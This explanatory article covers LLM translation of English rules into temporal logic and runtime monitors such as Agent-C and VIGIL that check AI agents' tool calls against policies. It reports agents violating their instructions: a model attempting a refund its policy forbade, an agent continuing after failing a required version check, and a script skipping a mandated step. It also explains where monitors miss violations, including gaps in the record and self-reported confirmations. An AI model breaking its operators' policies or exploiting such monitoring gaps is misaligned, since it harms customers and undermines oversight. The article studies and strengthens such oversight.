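Newer models did much better in a June 2026 study. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 different formulas at random and added rewritten versions of many of them. A program turned the formulas into English by fixed rules, and language models paraphrased the results. When the propositions were placeholders, Claude Opus 4.7 translated the English into an equivalent formula 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67%. When the propositions were coloured regions that a robot could visit, Claude succeeded only 48% of the time. The two sets of formulas differ somewhat,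 but the drop suggests that grounding remains difficult.

The highest success rates come from *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, August 2026). Six models translated each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times. The share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

| Study | Sentences | Propositions | Scoring | Best result |
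|---|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | Filled-in templates | System matches phrases with known facts | Apparently verdicts on two traces | 46–60% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 fields | System picks from a list of definitions | Equivalence with one formula | 27.8% |
| Bayat and colleagues, placeholders | Paraphrases of random formulas | Already in the sentence | Equivalence with one formula | 69% |
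| Bayat and colleagues, coloured regions | Instructions for a robot | Model matches phrases with regions | Equivalence with one formula | 48% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 real requirements | Model makes up its own | Human judgement | 83% |

Differences between models explain part of the spread. The system with the 27.8% result is built on a 3-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. The tasks also differ. Some let the model make up its own propositions, so it can't pick the wrong one from a list.

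The scoring method also matters, because an English sentence often has several reasonable translations and an equivalence check accepts only one. For example, Bayat and colleagues' instructions to the models include the sentence "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold", which they translate as prop_1 → G prop_2. This formula applies only if prop_1 is true at the first step. If the sentence were about an alarm and a locked door, most people would take it to apply whenever the alarm sounds, which is G(alarm → G locked). A model that chose this reading for a similar test sentence would get no credit.

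Newcomb and Ochoa judged the formulas by hand and accepted any that captured the requirement. This is fairer to the models, but the scores depend on who is judging. There were 15 requirements, so each accounts for almost 7 percentage points of a model's score.

### What makes a rule hard to translate

Bayat and colleagues analysed several measures together to see which ones predict a failed translation. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the formula's automaton cut the odds of a correct translation by more than half. The same increase in the size of the formula itself cut the odds by about a third, and the same increase in the nesting of temporal operators cut them by about a quarter. The length of the English sentence made little difference.

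Short rules can still be hard. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, one requirement allows manual override except under two special conditions. Only 17% of the translations were correct. A typical wrong answer, with clearer names for the propositions, was

G((automatic ∧ ¬special1 ∧ ¬special2) → X overrideAllowed)

This formula specifies when override must be allowed, but not when it must be forbidden, so a system that always allows override satisfies it. The formula lacks a prohibition that applies under the special conditions.

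Another difficult requirement was that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Only 27% of the translations were correct, because many covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. But every model always correctly translated a more complicated rule for retrying a failed connection until one of several events occurs. The wording of that rule corresponds closely to "if" and "until". Many everyday norms have exceptions or give people different roles, so they may be harder for language models to translate than their length suggests.

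Some models also used separate propositions for successful and unsuccessful connections, instead of one proposition and its negation. The logic then allows both to be true at the same step.

One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm it, as Bayat and colleagues' software does before it plans anything. The software uses fixed rules for this translation, so a language model cannot introduce another misunderstanding at this step. But the rules translate p U q as "p holds until q holds", so a user who wanted W, which doesn't require q ever to hold, could easily approve U.

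Planning rarely failed when the formula was correct. In the coloured regions, the software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated instructions it could handle, and every controller it found satisfied its formula.

### A refund rule and a record of calls

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls. The model writes the name of a function and its inputs, such as refund(order 17), and other software runs the function and returns the result. The software can record every call, which makes labelling much easier than for a robot with a camera.

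Here is a short record from a shop's agent, with the verdicts of a monitor for ¬refund W verified:

| Step | Call | Result | Label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lookup(order 17) | Order found | {lookup} | Undecided |
| 2 | verify("Ana") | No such customer | { } | Undecided |
| 3 | refund(order 17) | Money paid | {refund} | Violated |

The label at step 2 has to depend on the result of the call. If every call to the verification tool produced the label "verified", the failed attempt would satisfy the formula and the monitor would accept the refund.

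If the verification succeeds instead, the formula is true whatever happens next, so the agent could refund someone else's order. The rule should require the agent to verify the owner of the order it refunds. In LTL, this takes a separate formula for every order, such as ¬refund17 W verifiedOwner17. Designers of rules for tool-calling agents therefore use languages with variables, so one rule can cover all orders.

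These languages describe finite traces, because a conversation with a customer ends. Most of the rules are safety properties, so a program that checks each call before running it can prevent violations such as the refund at step 3. For a rule such as "after opening a file, close it", the program has to wait until the session ends to detect a violation.

### Blocking a call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C that checks tool calls as the language model writes them. Its rules have forms such as "Before" and "After", which the system translates into first-order logic over finite traces. The refund rule would become:

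If the agent refunds an order x at step t, then it successfully verified the owner of x at some step t′ < t.

Agent-C then works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to the record and looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions on numbers, text and other data can all be true together, determines whether the record could still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules.
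4. If it could, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards it and has the model try again. After a set number of failures, the model gets an error message.

If Agent-C can access a model's internal probabilities, it can discard just the last part of the text and resume from there. It has to request the whole call again when using commercial models that don't expose these probabilities.

Kamath and colleagues prove that a compliant record remains compliant after Agent-C accepts another call. For an "After" rule, this means only that the agent could still make the required call. If the agent stops without making it, the session ends with an error, but the violation has already happened.

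Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, where another language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline. The benchmark has 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a written policy for the agent. The table gives the results for two commercial models.

| Model | Compliance without Agent-C | Compliance with Agent-C | Tasks completed without Agent-C | Tasks completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
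| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Agents completed more tasks when a program blocked some of their calls. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, which counts a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy. An agent that used to break a rule to finish a task now gets credit if it finishes without breaking one.

The open model Qwen3-32B gained more, with its completion rate on the shop tasks rising from 26% to 53%. A different safeguard, DynaGuard, reduced the rate to 10%. DynaGuard has a second language model judge the agent's behaviour against a policy in ordinary English.

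In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions included a policy forbidding it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human. The researchers also wrote 34 tests in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Agent-C prevented harm in all of them, while some agents without it caused harm in more than a fifth of the shop tests.

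### Checking agents against their instructions

For Agent-C, the researchers wrote the rules by hand from the policies. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the instructions that come with "skills", packages of tools and guidance that people can install for their agents. A language model translates these instructions into formal rules, which take forms found in the catalogue of LTL patterns, such as absence, precedence and response. An SMT solver then checks the agent's calls against the rules.

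In one example from software for self-driving cars, an agent estimates how the car's camera is moving, and another tool uses the estimate to find moving objects. The agent must validate the estimate before the other tool uses it, but in a recorded run the agent validated only the final output. Each call was acceptable by itself, so a program that checked one call at a time would have missed the violation.

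Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, which they had labelled as violating the instructions or not. They compared it with three other methods:

| Method | Violating runs detected, out of 72 | False alarms, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| A language model that reads the whole record | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, which allows only listed kinds of call | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, which checks rules when certain calls come up | 34 | 12 |

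VIGIL detected 95.8% of the violating runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. But nearly half of the runs in this test contained violations. If only one run in twenty did, and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

On two other collections of runs, VIGIL was only slightly better than the best alternative, with F1 scores of 0.942 against 0.941 and 0.963 against 0.960. A single call usually reveals the violation in those collections, so rules about order add little.

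These tests measure how well VIGIL recognises violations in recorded runs, not how well agents work under its supervision. VIGIL raised a false alarm on one in ten of the harmless runs. If it blocked a call with each false alarm, some agents would have to find another way to finish a legitimate task or ask a human for approval.

The researchers also ran published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless substitutes for the external programs. In 216 runs, VIGIL raised 44 alarms, of which 34 were correct. In one run, the instructions told the agent to stop if a program was missing or out of date. The agent checked the version, failed to confirm that it was recent enough, and carried on.

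### Beyond the rule and the record

A system like Agent-C guarantees that the recorded calls satisfy the written rule, even if the rule is wrong. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has. Kamath and colleagues' rule checks only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not whose card it is. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, an agent could send the money to a stranger's gift card and still comply with the rule.

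A rule can also be too strict. The same policy lets the agent identify customers by email, or by name and postcode. The researchers' example rule accepts only the email check, so an agent under this rule alone would have to turn away customers it had properly identified by name and postcode.

Language models make similar mistakes when they write the rules. VIGIL had to enforce an instruction about bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk" when it translated the instruction, so VIGIL raised an alarm when an agent moved a single appointment.

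Other failures come from gaps in the record. In one violation that VIGIL missed, an agent ran a script that was supposed to archive a file securely. The script made an unencrypted copy and immediately deleted the original, although the instructions required a check in between. The record contained the call to the script but none of the steps inside it. Agent-C similarly depends on the facts it looks up, and its designers assume that no other program changes them while the agent is working.

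Some important facts may enter the record only because the agent reports them. Kamath and colleagues added an "action_confirmed" tool to the benchmark. If the language model itself calls it, the record shows that the agent reported a confirmation, whether or not the customer gave one.

The agent's messages to the customer are not tool calls. If an agent looks up an address for a legitimate reason and then includes it in a reply to the wrong person, it has made no forbidden call, so Agent-C would let the message through.
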